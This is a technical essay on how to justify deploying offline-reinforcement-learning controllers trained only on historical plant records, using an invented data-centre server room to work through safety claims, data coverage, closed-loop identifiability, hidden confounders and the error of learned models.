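# Safety assurance for learned controllers trained only on historical operating data

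## Background: controllers learned from plant records, and what a safety claim about one must say

A learned controller is a program that sets the valves, fans, pumps or heaters of a physical plant using a rule that a machine-learning algorithm derived from data. For some industrial plants, the only data available are their own operating records. The algorithm does not operate the plant during training, so no one can observe how the finished controller behaves on the real plant until it starts running there. Safety assurance means deciding whether the evidence justifies letting the controller run.

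An owner might want such a controller to save energy, for example in a data centre. In *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) report that cooling uses 30 to 40% of a typical data centre's energy, and they trained a controller on historical logs to reduce that share. The same cooling equipment keeps the servers from overheating, so energy savings alone do not justify using the controller.

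### How plants run today

Most industrial control rests on the proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller. It compares a measurement, such as an air temperature, with a target called the setpoint. The difference is the error, and the controller computes its output from the present error, the error accumulated so far and how fast the error is changing. Engineers tune one number for each of these three terms. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), PID dominates the process industries because it works reasonably well in most applications, usually without a model of the process, and because its tuning rules are well established. Engineers often connect PID loops in a cascade, where the output of one loop becomes the setpoint of the next.

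Human operators often choose the setpoints for the control loops. Where the financial return justifies it, plants use model predictive control (MPC), which the IEEE Control Systems Society calls the most successful advanced technology in the field. At every step, an MPC controller uses an explicit model to predict the plant's behaviour some way ahead, searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted outcome within the plant's limits, applies the first action and repeats the process. MPC is expensive because of the model. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026), keeping a model valid as equipment, feedstocks and operating conditions change takes substantial work specific to each plant.

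According to Zhan and colleagues, server rooms usually have a separate PID controller on each cooling unit, which operators tune by hand and run conservatively to prevent overheating. Each controller responds only to its own sensors, regardless of what the neighbouring units are doing. A learned controller could coordinate them. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025) also recommends learned controllers for decisions like this, which are hard to model. On the basic control task, it found that a PID controller with three parameters did well enough, while the learned one took days to tune.

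### Why the controller cannot learn on the plant

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, normally works by trial and error. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) describes an algorithm that repeatedly tries actions, observes the results and uses them to improve its rule. Some of those actions are deliberately random, because an algorithm that only repeats what already works never finds anything better. If one action in twenty were random, a server room with a five-minute control step would receive about 14 arbitrary fan and valve settings a day.

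Few owners would let a controller learn by trial and error on their plant. Zhan and colleagues call interaction with the real system during training nearly impossible in data-centre cooling. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* (2026) starts from the same difficulty in tokamaks, the magnetic vessels used in fusion research, where trial and error is both costly and risky. Learning on a real plant is also slow. Standard research benchmarks often supply a million samples for a simple task, and a plant that produces one sample every five minutes would need nine and a half years to match that. Training in a simulator avoids the danger, but Zhan and colleagues argue that faithful simulators of a server room are expensive to build and calibrate, and still differ from the real room in ways that matter.

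Offline reinforcement learning trains a controller from a fixed set of past records, without trial and error on the plant.

### An invented server room

The calculations from here on use one invented example, a server room whose dimensions follow one of the two commercial rooms that Zhan and colleagues worked in. The room has 11 cooling units. Every five minutes a controller sets the fan speed and water-valve opening of each unit, which makes 22 numbers per step and 105,120 steps in a year. The owner has two years of records, or 210,240 steps, from when PID loops and human operators ran the room. The temperature limit is 25°C in the cold aisles, the corridors from which the servers draw their air. A violation is a control step at which any cold-aisle sensor reads above that limit.

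In the standard vocabulary, the *state* of the room is the set of measurements at a given step: aisle temperatures and humidities, the condition of each cooling unit, the temperature of the incoming water, and the power that the servers draw. In theory, a state contains everything that affects what happens next, but Schoellig and colleagues observe that engineers often use whatever measurements they have without knowing whether these make up the full state. The room, for instance, may have no sensor for heat stored in the floor. The *action* is the 22 settings. The *policy* is the learned controller, the rule that maps the state to an action. The *logging policy* is the mixture of PID loops and operators whose decisions produced the records.

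Training requires a *reward*, a number attached to each step, and the algorithm searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ. Zhan and colleagues used 0.99. With five-minute steps, this reduces a reward eight hours and twenty minutes ahead to 37% of its value, and one a full day ahead to under 6%.

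Their reward subtracts penalties for fan speed and valve opening, and a further penalty for warm air. The warm-air term for each sensor, before weighting, is ln(1 + e^(T − limit)), where T is the reading. With the limit at 25°C it comes to 0.31 at 24°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 1.31 at 26°C. The curve is smooth and has no step at the limit, so a policy can in principle trade a slightly warmer aisle for slower fans and come out ahead. A reward of this kind encourages safe temperatures without enforcing them. Researchers who want to treat safety separately add a *cost*, a second score that records only harm. In the invented room the cost is 1 at a step with a violation and 0 at every other step. (Control engineers often use "cost" for the whole objective, energy included, as Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) do in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems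 Engineering*.)

### From records to a policy

Each row of the records holds a state, the action that the logging policy took, and the state five minutes later. An algorithm can use these rows to fit a *dynamics model*, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual method, which is to choose the model's parameters to minimise the average squared difference between the predicted and recorded next states. A probabilistic version predicts a mean and a spread, to allow for randomness in the plant. Both versions average over the situations that the logging policy created, so a model with a low average error can still have a large error in situations that the policy seldom created.

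Training then takes place entirely inside the model, without the plant. The algorithm takes a recorded state, computes the policy's action, feeds both to the model, treats the prediction as the new state and repeats. A sequence of such predictions is a *rollout*, and the number of steps it covers is its *horizon*. The algorithm adds up the discounted reward along many rollouts and adjusts the policy until the total stops improving. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that the aisles stay cool with every fan at 20%. The optimiser searches for actions with high predicted reward, such as this one, and nothing in the procedure would reveal the error. The underlying problem is that the new policy may bring about combinations of state and action that the records barely contain. Schoellig and colleagues name this problem, *distribution shift*, as a key challenge of offline learning.

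Methods that use a dynamics model in this way are *model-based*. *Model-free* methods instead fit the policy directly to the records, or fit a value function, which estimates the total future reward of taking a given action in a given state. They face the same hazard, because an optimiser can also exploit an overestimated value. A dynamics model is easier to inspect, because it outputs temperatures that an engineer can compare with recorded ones. Luo and colleagues point out that a learned model can also be used to evaluate other policies, whereas a value function is tied to the policy behind its data. According to Schoellig and colleagues, model-free methods do not explicitly model their own estimation error and have no intrinsic guarantee, while model-based methods can quantify uncertainty and be combined with separate safety mechanisms. There is also slight evidence that model-based methods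 perform better. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Plasma Control in Nuclear Fusion* reports that they had the best average results on most objectives, but no method was ahead on every task, and the test environment was itself a model learned from past plasma shots. Zhan and colleagues combined the two approaches by fitting a thermal dynamics model and then training a value function on its internal representation of the room.

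### What a safety claim has to name

A usable safety claim about a controller names a hazard, a set of operating conditions, a time span, a rate and a level of confidence. If any of these is missing, two honest people can disagree about whether the controller meets the claim. For the invented room, the claim might be that, while the servers draw between 300 and 600 kW and at most one cooling unit is out of service, the probability that any cold-aisle sensor reads above 25°C at any control step in a year is at most 5%, and that the evidence supports this figure with 95% confidence. An assessor could not test a claim that merely said "the controller is safe", and "the controller kept the room below 25°C" is testable but describes only past operation.

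A safety claim needs to define the hazard because a reading of 25.1°C is not harmful in itself. The temperature limit is a proxy for something worse, such as servers shutting down, and engineers set it partly by convention. Zhan and colleagues used a limit of 25°C in the commercial rooms and 22°C on their small test rig, to make the task harder. A run with no violations at the 25°C limit could have many at the 22°C limit.

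A safety claim should cover only the operating conditions for which the records provide evidence. If the records contain no hour with two cooling units down, the claim should not cover that case. The room must then rely on something else, typically an *independent protection layer*, which is a safeguard, such as a hard-wired trip, that works even if the controller fails.

A violation probability means little without the time span it covers. For a controller that runs continuously and acts every five minutes, a chance of one in 10,000 per control step amounts to between ten and eleven violations a year on average.

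Rate and confidence are easy to confuse, since both are probabilities and both often appear as "95%". The rate describes how the plant behaves, while confidence describes how far the evidence could be misleading. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a theorem that limits the *average* cost with high probability over the randomness of learning and model sampling. The paper states that this does not guarantee that every actual run stays within the limit, but the theorem could easily be misread to mean that nearly every run is safe.

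A fully stated safety claim can serve as the top-level claim of a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specified use and setting.

### Three ways of counting failure

The claim above is stated as the probability of at least one violation in a year. Much of the research literature uses a different measure, and the choice of measure can change whether a controller is judged safe.

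The most common measure is the expected discounted cost. The requirement is E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d, where cₜ is the cost at step t, γ is the discount factor, E is the average over all possible runs, and d is a threshold. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, say this measure is popular because it has the same mathematical structure as the reward, so existing algorithms can handle it with small changes. A simpler measure is the share of time over the limit, which Zhan and colleagues used to compare controllers on their test rig. The strictest of the three is the probability that the state leaves the safe set at any step of the period. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, define safety this way. They call a policy (1 − δ)-safe if the whole trajectory stays inside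 the safe set with probability at least 1 − δ.

Two hypothetical policies for the server room exceed the 25°C cold-aisle limit in different ways. The first exceeds it for one hour on the hottest afternoon of every year. The second stays within it for nineteen years in twenty, but in the twentieth the room stays over the limit for ten days. The discounted cost below uses γ = 0.99 and averages over a random starting time.

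| Invented policy | Expected discounted cost | Share of time over 25°C | Probability of any violation in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour over the limit every summer | 0.011 | 0.011% | 100% |
| Ten days over the limit, one year in twenty | 0.137 | 0.137% | 5% |

If the owner caps the discounted cost at 0.1, the summer-hour policy stays well under the cap, although it is certain to break the limit every year. The ten-day policy exceeds the cap but meets a 5% target for the probability of any violation. Chen and colleagues note that limits on cumulative cost permit a violation in every trajectory, so long as the total stays under the threshold. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, also treat the cumulative and probabilistic requirements as different problems, although a suitable choice of cost can make one imply the other.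 For process plants, Bloor and colleagues judge constraints on expected cost "typically insufficient for most engineering systems".

Discounting makes matters worse because the score then depends heavily on the starting point. If discounting starts on 1 January, the summer-hour policy scores practically zero, because 0.99 raised to the fifty-thousandth power is less than 10⁻²⁰⁰. If it starts when the hot hour begins, the same policy scores 11.4. A summary that omits the starting point is therefore close to meaningless.

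The probability of at least one violation can never exceed the expected number of violations, an inequality that Wachi and colleagues use to connect the formulations. Chen and colleagues use it to show that keeping the expected share of time over the limit at or below δ divided by the number of steps guarantees a probability of any violation of at most δ. For the invented room and δ = 5%, that share is 0.05/105,120, or about one five-minute step in twenty years. This condition is often far stricter than necessary. The ten-day policy meets the 5% target, yet its time over the limit is 2,880 times the permitted share, because ten days contain 2,880 control steps. The bound is tight only when each incident lasts a single step, and overheating lasts longer than that. Keeping the time share under 5% is too weak a condition. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019)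 lists it among the "necessary but not sufficient conditions" for 95% safety over the whole period.

The probability of any violation counts one reading of 25.1°C the same as ten days of overheating, so an owner who cares about duration has to state a second limit. This probability is also hard to train against. Wachi and colleagues note that most work replaces it with an approximation. The method of Mestres and colleagues handles it directly, but each update needs fresh runs of the current policy. If only records are available, those runs would have to come from the learned model, and the resulting guarantee would apply to the model rather than the plant. Still, if a single excursion can cause the damage, the safety claim should use this probability, even if the training used a different measure.

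### What a clean trial run proves

Suppose the owner lets the new controller run the room for 90 days and sees no violation. If each day independently has probability p of a violation, the chance of n clean days in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5%, so it solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is about 3/n for small p. This approximation applies to any n independent trials without a failure and is called the *rule of three*.

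For 90 days without a violation, the bound is 3.3% a day, or about 12 days with a violation in a year. The trial is therefore too short to rule out that the controller breaks the limit once a month, though it does not show that the controller does so.

Counting control steps instead of days does not lower the bound for the year. Ninety days contain 25,920 steps, and 3/25,920 is much smaller than 3/90, but multiplied by the 105,120 steps in a year it again gives about 12. The finer count also breaks the assumption of independence, because an aisle that is too warm now will probably still be too warm in five minutes. If an excursion typically lasts two hours, or 24 steps, a clean trial limits the year to about 12 excursions, or some 290 steps over the limit rather than 12.

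The annual claim requires much more operating data. To show from violation-free operation alone, with 95% confidence, that the probability of any violation in a year is at most 5%, the owner needs 3/0.05 = 60 years without a violation. A single violation in n years raises the upper bound on that probability from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the owner would need a longer record. No trial will last 60 years, so most of the support for such a claim has to come from other kinds of evidence.

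The rule also assumes that the controller, the plant and the mix of conditions they meet stay the same. A trial from January to March doesn't test the controller on August afternoons. The two years of records include two Augusts, but the logging policy ran the room then, so they are not trials of the new policy. Retraining also resets the count. Zhan and colleagues present the ability to collect new data and retrain the policy every few months as an advantage of their system, and it is one for a plant that changes slowly. But an owner who replaces the policy every quarter and treats each version as new never has more than a quarter of violation-free operation with the current version, and so can never exclude a rate of 12 violations a year by this rule alone.

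## Checking what the operating records can and cannot show

Before any trial, the two years of server-room records are the only evidence of how the room responds. The settings in them came from PID loops and operators keeping the room cool, not from experiments to learn about it. An assessor should examine the records before anyone trains a controller on them, because they have some defects that no algorithm can repair afterwards.

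### Narrow operation

A controller that works well leaves little variation in its operating records. Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022) explain in *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning* that a learning controller in a live cooling plant has to act cautiously, so it never tries most combinations of conditions and settings. Human operators are at least as cautious. In the invented room, the fans might have run almost always between 60 and 80% of full speed for two years.

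*Coverage* means how well the records represent the states and actions that the new policy will visit. Bounds on a policy's behaviour require coverage to be expressed as a ratio of probabilities, but histograms are enough for a first look. The records cannot cover every combination of settings. Even if each of the room's 22 settings had only three levels, there would be 31 billion combinations, and the records contain only 210,240 steps. The records need to cover the combinations that the new policy would use under the conditions stated in the safety claim.

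Row counts overstate coverage. If 300 rows show the servers drawing more than 550 kW, but all of them come from one 25-hour stretch in July, the records contain only one example of high load. Where the records cover some conditions poorly, the owner can collect more varied data, keep the policy away from those conditions or drop them from the claim.

### A perfect fit to the wrong plant

Operating records can cover every temperature the room will reach and still not show how the controls affect it. For one aisle, let s be the temperature in degrees above the setpoint, and let a be the adjustment to its cooling unit, where a negative number means more cooling. Suppose that five minutes later the temperature above the setpoint is s' = As + Ba, where A is the fraction of the deviation that remains if nobody adjusts the unit, and B is the effect per unit of adjustment.

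Throughout the two years, the logging policy was a = −0.4s. Substituting this gives s' = (A − 0.4B)s, and the log shows s' = 0.7s, so A − 0.4B = 0.7. Many pairs of values for A and B satisfy this equation.

| Candidate plant | Logged rule, a = −0.4s | New rule, a = −1.2s |
|---|---|---|
| A = 0.9, B = 0.5 | s' = 0.7s | s' = 0.3s, the deviation dies away |
| A = 0.5, B = −0.5 | s' = 0.7s | s' = 1.1s, the deviation grows |
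| A = 1.7, B = 2.5 | s' = 0.7s | s' = −1.3s, it overshoots and grows |

All three candidates fit the log perfectly. If the second is the true one, the new rule turns a deviation of 1°C into nearly 10°C within two hours, because 1.1²⁴ is 9.8. Pelckmans (2010) derives the general result in *System Identification, Lecture 8*. In the notation used here, adding any number γ to B and 0.4γ to A leaves the fit unchanged. His version includes random disturbances, so noise in the temperature does not reveal which candidate is true. Ten more years of the same operation would not reveal it either, and testing the model on rows held back from training would show no error.

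An engineer would object that more cooling cannot warm the aisle, which excludes the second candidate. The third is also implausible, because deviations would grow by 70% every five minutes if the unit were left alone. If B is positive and A is at most 1, then B is at most 0.75, and the new rule gives a factor between 0.1 and 0.7, which is stable. But this result depends on those two physical assumptions as well as the records, and a neural network trained on the log does not include them unless somebody builds them in. In a room with 11 units, even the signs are less certain, because a faster fan may draw cold air away from a neighbouring aisle.

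van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2019), in *Data informativity*, treat the general linear case without noise. With n state variables and m actions, the records determine the plant only if the table of recorded states and actions has rank n + m, meaning that no column can be computed from the others by a linear formula. One fixed linear feedback rule computes every action from the state, so the rank cannot exceed n. Their theorem on stabilisation then has a sobering consequence. Under one fixed rule, the only linear feedback certain to stabilise every plant that fits the log is the rule that produced the log.

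Operating records can sometimes help in designing a controller even when they do not identify the plant. In one example, two recorded transitions of an unstable plant are enough to find a stabilising controller, although infinitely many plants fit the data. However, the standard problem of minimising a quadratic cost requires essentially the same data as identifying the plant. An owner who wants to save energy faces a problem closer to this second one.

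Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1977), in *Identification of processes in closed loop*, showed that standard methods can correctly estimate a plant model from data recorded under feedback in a number of cases, and that accuracy is not necessarily worse than without feedback. Data recorded under a fixed control rule can be enough to identify the plant if the rule is nonlinear, or complex enough relative to the plant. Bittencourt, Isaksson and colleagues (2015), in *An Algorithm for Finding Process Identification Intervals from Normal Operating Data*, judge that a PID controller is unlikely to meet the complexity condition when the plant model is of high order. In their experience, data recorded under feedback with a constant setpoint "very rarely leads to useful models".

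### Breaking the tie

A second feedback rule supplies the missing equation. Suppose an operator retuned the loop for a week to a = −0.6s, and the log for that week shows s' = 0.6s. Now A − 0.4B = 0.7 and A − 0.6B = 0.6, so B = 0.5 and A = 0.9. Pelckmans shows that two different gains are enough in this one-variable case. *Identification of linear, multivariable systems operating under linear feedback control* (Ljung, Gustavsson and Söderström, 1974) analyses controllers that alternate between several linear rules. The dates when operators retuned the PID loops are therefore among the most useful entries in a plant's records, but a database of temperatures and valve positions may not contain them.

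A setpoint test moves the target while the loop keeps running. If the setpoint rises by r degrees, the rule becomes a = −0.4(s − r) and the plant follows s' = 0.7s + 0.4Br. For r = 1, the first candidate predicts a temperature at the next step 0.2°C higher than it would without the change, and the second predicts one 0.2°C lower. A recorded manual intervention also distinguishes the candidates, because the temperature temporarily stops determining the action.

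Such tests need not disturb the plant much. Suppose random disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.2°C per step, and a test randomly moves the setpoint up or down by 1°C at each step. After 100 steps, a little over eight hours, the standard error of B is 0.2/(0.4 × √100) = 0.05. That is small enough to distinguish 0.5 from −0.5 easily and 0.5 from 0.4 barely. Moves of 0.5°C would take four times as long to give the same precision. *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems* shows that a test in a plant with many loops need not move every setpoint.

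Bittencourt and colleagues searched for such episodes in 37 months of ordinary records from 195 control loops at a chemical plant. Their algorithm first looks for a change in the setpoint, or in the input if an operator has taken manual control. It then checks that the output varied, that the estimation is numerically sound and that the input improves predictions made from the output's own past. About 1.45% of the samples passed, including every interval in which the plant's engineers were known to have run tests. A similar share of the server room's two years of records would give about ten and a half days of direct evidence about what the controls do. This is a rough estimate, because the algorithm looked only for data suited to tuning single loops and deliberately skipped steady operation.

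### Causes that nobody recorded

Operators often know things that the sensors do not measure. Suppose a heavy computing job warms an aisle by 3°C and extra cooling lowers its temperature by 1°C. The operators see the job schedule and raise the cooling in advance, but the records do not include the schedule. The table gives the average temperature change over 1,000 invented hours, with the number of hours in brackets.

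| | Heavy job | No heavy job | All hours, as recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operators raised the cooling | +2°C (180) | −1°C (40) | +1.45°C (220) |
| Operators left it alone | +3°C (20) | 0°C (780) | +0.08°C (800) |

Extra cooling lowers the temperature by 1°C, with or without a job. A model trained only on the last column learns that extra cooling raises it by almost 1.4°C. A controller trained inside that model would switch the cooling off to save energy, and the model would predict a cooler room. The model would also predict well on the records, because extra cooling is a reliable sign of heat as long as the operators control it.

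More data does not remove this error. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that fitting a model directly to data recorded under feedback can fail to identify the true plant even with infinite data, because the same disturbance affects both the input and the output. The causality test of Bittencourt and colleagues did reject a stretch of data in which an outside disturbance moved a temperature while the input barely changed, but it would not detect this error, because the cooling in the server room does help to predict the heat.

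A wrong sign is the clearest symptom, but a milder case may only make the cooling look weak. A better test relies on the fact that fans do not create computing work. If the cooling settings help predict the next hour's server power, even after accounting for everything else measured, the operators were probably acting on information missing from the records. The assessor should then ask the operators what that information was. In this example, adding the job schedule to the state would fix the problem.

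Hidden causes also make manual interventions less reliable as evidence. An intervention breaks the link between A and B, but operators usually intervene for a reason, and that reason may itself affect the temperature. A setpoint test at a randomly chosen time is better evidence than an equally large manual change because its timing does not depend on such reasons.

### Accidents that are missing

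Even if the two years of records contain no violation, they provide little evidence about rare ones. By the calculation behind the rule of three, the old controller's annual probability of a violation could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. Records without a violation also contain no observations of how the aisles behave above 25°C, so the dynamics model has to extrapolate in the range that matters for the safety claim.

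The assessor should first check whether the records show no accidents because none happened. A power failure may have stopped the logging along with the cooling, or an engineer may have deleted a bad day's data before handing over the rest. Alarm histories and repair tickets can expose such gaps. Near misses are the next best evidence, such as hours above 24°C or the half hour after a cooling unit failed. Commissioning tests can also help, since they sometimes include a deliberate loss of cooling. Records from another site can help the assessor decide what to look for, but Chervonyi and colleagues warn that policies trained at one facility may not carry over to a similar one.

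### Delays, faulty sensors and worn equipment

Suppose chilled water takes 15 minutes to affect the temperature in an aisle. A model that predicts only five minutes ahead from the current state and action will estimate that the valve has almost no effect, so the optimiser will close it. An engineer can detect a delay by plotting the temperature response to each setting at increasing lags, using the setpoint tests if there are any. The usual remedy is to include recent actions and readings in the state. Bloor and colleagues describe a polymerisation controller whose designers did this.

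Feedback can hide a faulty sensor. If a sensor drifts until it reads 1°C too low, the PID loop still holds the reading at the setpoint, so the recorded temperature looks correct while the aisle is 1°C warmer. Other records can reveal the drift, because a neighbouring sensor reads warmer and the cooling unit works less for the same server load. A stuck sensor is easier to find, because real temperatures never stay identical to the last decimal for hours. Engineers should mark faulty stretches and leave them out, because filling them with a smooth line would train the model on stable conditions that never occurred.

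Controllers can hide wear in the same way. Anantharaman, Gonzalez Rojas and colleagues (2025), in *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data*, studied fouling, the build-up of deposits that slows heat transfer. The controller compensates by supplying a hotter stream, so the fouling appears in the control action while the controlled temperature stays near its target. They proved that data recorded under such control, without deliberate tests, cannot identify the complete system but can identify the changing heat-transfer coefficient if the other physical constants are known. The proof assumes a simple proportional controller and the data were simulated, so the study supports the principle more than any particular number for a real plant.

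Suppose a cooling coil in the server room steadily loses 20% of its effect over the two years. A model fitted to all the records learns the average effect, which is an eighth higher than today's. An engineer can detect the decline by comparing valve openings at the start and end of the records for the same load and weather. Maintenance logs help to date the changes, and recent data should carry more weight. The plant will keep ageing after the controller takes over, so engineers have to keep making this comparison during operation.

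### How offline methods fare on records like these

*NeoRL-2* (Gao, Tu and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that imitates several of these defects in seven simulated tasks. Each task provides a fixed set of records for training and a simulator for testing the result. One task involves a water pipeline with a delay of 25 steps, and another involves landing a rocket in changing wind. The records for a pair of sprung masses came from a PID controller, and a fusion task offers only 2,000 training samples. In a running-robot task with a speed limit, the records contain no violations, so a method has to learn to stay within the limit without any examples of exceeding it. The policies that produced the records are all deterministic, and most are of middling quality.

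The scores run from 0 for random actions to 100 for a strong policy trained by trial and error in the simulator. Gao and colleagues tested nine offline methods. *Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (Han, Fang and colleagues, 2026) later added ACPO. This method keeps the new policy close to the logging policy and adjusts the form and strength of that restriction during training.

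| Task | Controller that made the data | Best of the nine methods (2025) | ACPO (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline, long delay | 69.3 | 82.0 | 95.2 |
| Blood glucose, varying delay | 73.9 | 75.1 | 94.9 |
| Rocket, changing wind | 75.3 | 79.7 | 84.6 |
| Hopping robot, varying friction | 28.7 | 35.1 | 33.7 |
| Sprung masses, PID data | 56.6 | 78.7 | 74.9 |
| Fusion, very few data | 48.8 | 59.6 | 61.8 |
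| Running robot, safe data only | 73.6 | 71.2 | 67.1 |

The third column takes the best score on each task, whichever method achieved it, so it overstates how well any single method did. None of the nine methods beat the data by five points on more than three of the seven tasks. The model-based methods were the least stable, and one of them scored −422 on the running robot. ACPO, by contrast, made clear gains on most tasks, although its rocket result is uncertain because there were only three training runs per task. On the running robot, all ten methods scored below the controller that produced the data. ACPO's shortfall there was smaller than the spread between its runs, but nothing in the table suggests that these methods can improve on a safe controller when the records show only safe behaviour near a hard limit.

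The benchmark is easier than a plant in two ways. Gao and colleagues tuned each method by running the finished policies in the simulator, and a plant owner has no such simulator. The policies also receive measurements of the wind and friction, so those tasks test changing conditions rather than hidden causes. The good results on the PID data do not prove that fixed feedback is harmless, because the masses have target positions and their many short runs may contain more variation than records from a room held at one setpoint.

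### Checks before training

If the records fail one of these checks, they cannot support a claim about the affected settings or conditions until a planned test or new data fills the gap.

- List which controller ran the room in each period, with every retuning and setpoint change, and try to predict each action from the measured state. If the prediction is almost exact throughout, the records cannot show what that action does, and only a test or independent physical knowledge can.
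- Count separate episodes, not rows, for each condition in the safety claim. A condition with no episodes has to leave the claim.
- Ask the operators what they acted on, and test whether the cooling settings predict later server power. An important cause that nobody can reconstruct rules out the estimated effect of those settings.
- Plot the temperature response to each setting over several hours. If the sign is wrong or no response appears at any lag, the model should not go into training.
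- Compare the cold-aisle sensors with their neighbours and with calibration records. If their error could exceed the usual margin below 25°C, the records cannot even show whether the old controller kept the limit.
- Compare the first and last months at matching load and weather. If someone has since replaced a chiller or rearranged the aisles, the earlier records describe a different plant.

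## Measuring the error of the learned plant model

Suppose the server-room records pass these checks and an engineer fits a dynamics model to them. The controller will train entirely inside that model, so the engineer needs to know how wrong it is. The only way to measure this from records is to compare the model's predictions with recorded temperatures. The measured error depends heavily on which rows the engineer uses and how far ahead the model predicts.

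### Which rows to hold out

The usual test in machine learning is to train on a random 90% of the rows and measure the prediction error on the other 10%. On plant records, this makes the model look more accurate than it is, because neighbouring rows are five minutes apart and almost identical. At least one immediate neighbour would be in the training set for 99% of the test rows, so a model that had only memorised the training rows would score well.

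Holding out a whole later period avoids this. If the two years of records began in January, the engineer could train on the first 18 months and test on the last six, which include an August. The equipment ages between training and testing, as it will between training and use.

In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) rebuilt a dynamics model for a four-legged robot, the ANYmal D, and trained it on eight of ten 20-second recordings. The model's one-step error was 60% higher on the two unseen recordings than on the eight training recordings. Singh also found that the published evaluation code paired each state with the action from one step earlier, which raised the published model's one-step error by 55%. This mistake is easy to make with plant databases. It would occur in the server room if the database stamped valve commands at the end of each interval and temperatures at the start.

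### One step and many steps

An aisle temperature barely changes in five minutes, so a model that always predicts "no change" will have a small one-step error. Any score should therefore be compared with simple baselines, such as the last reading, the average of the training data, or the reading at the same time yesterday.

Small errors also accumulate when a model runs on its own output. Suppose a model predicts 0.05°C too warm at every step, and 99% of any error carries over to the next step. After two hours the prediction is 1.1°C too warm, and after a day 4.7°C. To measure the accumulated error, the engineer starts the model from a recorded state, feeds it the recorded actions and its own predictions, and compares the result with the recorded temperatures after an hour, six hours and a day. If the test also supplies the recorded weather and server load, the measured error doesn't include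 errors in forecasting them.

The model with the lower one-step error can even be the worse one over many steps. Singh compared a model trained to predict one step ahead with one trained on its own rollouts, holding out each of the ten recordings in turn. At 368 steps, about seven seconds of walking, the one-step model's error was 5.9 times as large as the other model's, and it was larger on every recording. On two recordings, the one-step model did much worse than predicting the training average. Yet on short test windows it was slightly more accurate at one step.

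### Moments when somebody changed a setting

Most rows record the plant under routine control, so they dominate the average error. Suppose a model is off by 0.1°C on routine steps and by 1.5°C on steps with an informative change. If those make up 1.45% of all steps, the share Bittencourt and colleagues found at the chemical plant they studied, the average error is 0.12°C. The engineer should score the informative steps separately, because they show whether the model correctly predicts the effects of the controls.

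A model can have a low average error and still miss the effect of the control inputs. *Towards Scalable Physically Consistent Neural Networks* (2022) compares thermal models of a three-zone building on more than 750 three-day stretches. One was an LSTM, a standard neural network that carries a memory from step to step. Its average error was 1.27°C, lower than that of every linear model, but its predictions hardly changed whether the researchers heated a zone, cooled it or did neither. They suspect that the network had learned to predict temperature from the weather alone, because all the building's past controllers had reacted to the weather in similar ways. Networks with the direction of heat flow built in responded correctly, but their average errors, between 1.17 and 1.25°C, were only slightly lower than that of the LSTM, which would be useless for control.

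An engineer can look for this fault without new data. *Physically Consistent Neural Networks for building thermal modeling* (2021) describes a test that replays recorded inputs through the model with all, half or none of the recorded heating power, to see whether the predicted temperatures separate as they should. The test exposes a missing response or a wrong sign, but it cannot confirm the size of the response because the data don't show what the building would have done with less heating.

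Checking the size of a predicted effect requires a real effect to compare it with. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) measured real effects in a simulator, which can restart from the same state with different actions. For three models of a simulated running robot, the predicted effects of actions were further from the true effects than a prediction of no effect. A plant cannot restart from the same state, but engineers can measure the average effect of a setpoint change by testing it at random times, then compare that with the average effect the model predicts.

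### What the DeepThermal figures cover

*DeepThermal* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that recommends combustion settings to the operators of coal-fired power stations. Its boiler simulator is a recurrent network trained on one to two years of operating records, with a row every 20 to 30 seconds. The network has three blocks, which follow the process from grinding the coal to burning it to raising steam. The table compares the simulator's error with that of four standard predictors.

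| Predictor | Root-mean-square error (RMSE) | Mean absolute error (MAE) |
|---|---|---|
| ARIMA, a classical forecasting method | 0.305 | 0.266 |
| Boosted regression trees | 0.197 | 0.265 |
| Feedforward neural network | 0.0205 | 0.0273 |
| LSTM | 0.00169 | 0.0250 |
| DeepThermal simulator | 0.000654 | 0.00155 |

The simulator has the lowest error in both columns, 2.6 times lower than the LSTM by RMSE and 16 times lower by MAE. However, the column labels cannot both be right, because the RMSE of a set of errors is never smaller than their MAE, and here it is smaller for four of the five predictors. The RMSE column may actually hold mean squared errors, which would fit every row. Taking the square root would then give an RMSE of 0.026 for the simulator and 0.041 for the LSTM, a ratio of only 1.6.

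The paper gives no units for these figures. It also doesn't state how many steps ahead the model predicted, what period the predictions covered, or how accurate a prediction of no change would have been. That baseline could be hard to beat if most boiler readings change little in 30 seconds.

Even with those details, the figures would average over the combinations of coal feed and air valve settings that the operators chose. The learned policy is meant to recommend different combinations, and the table does not report the error for those. Zhan and colleagues do not fully trust the DeepThermal simulator either, and filter its output before training on it.

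### Noise in the plant and ignorance in the model

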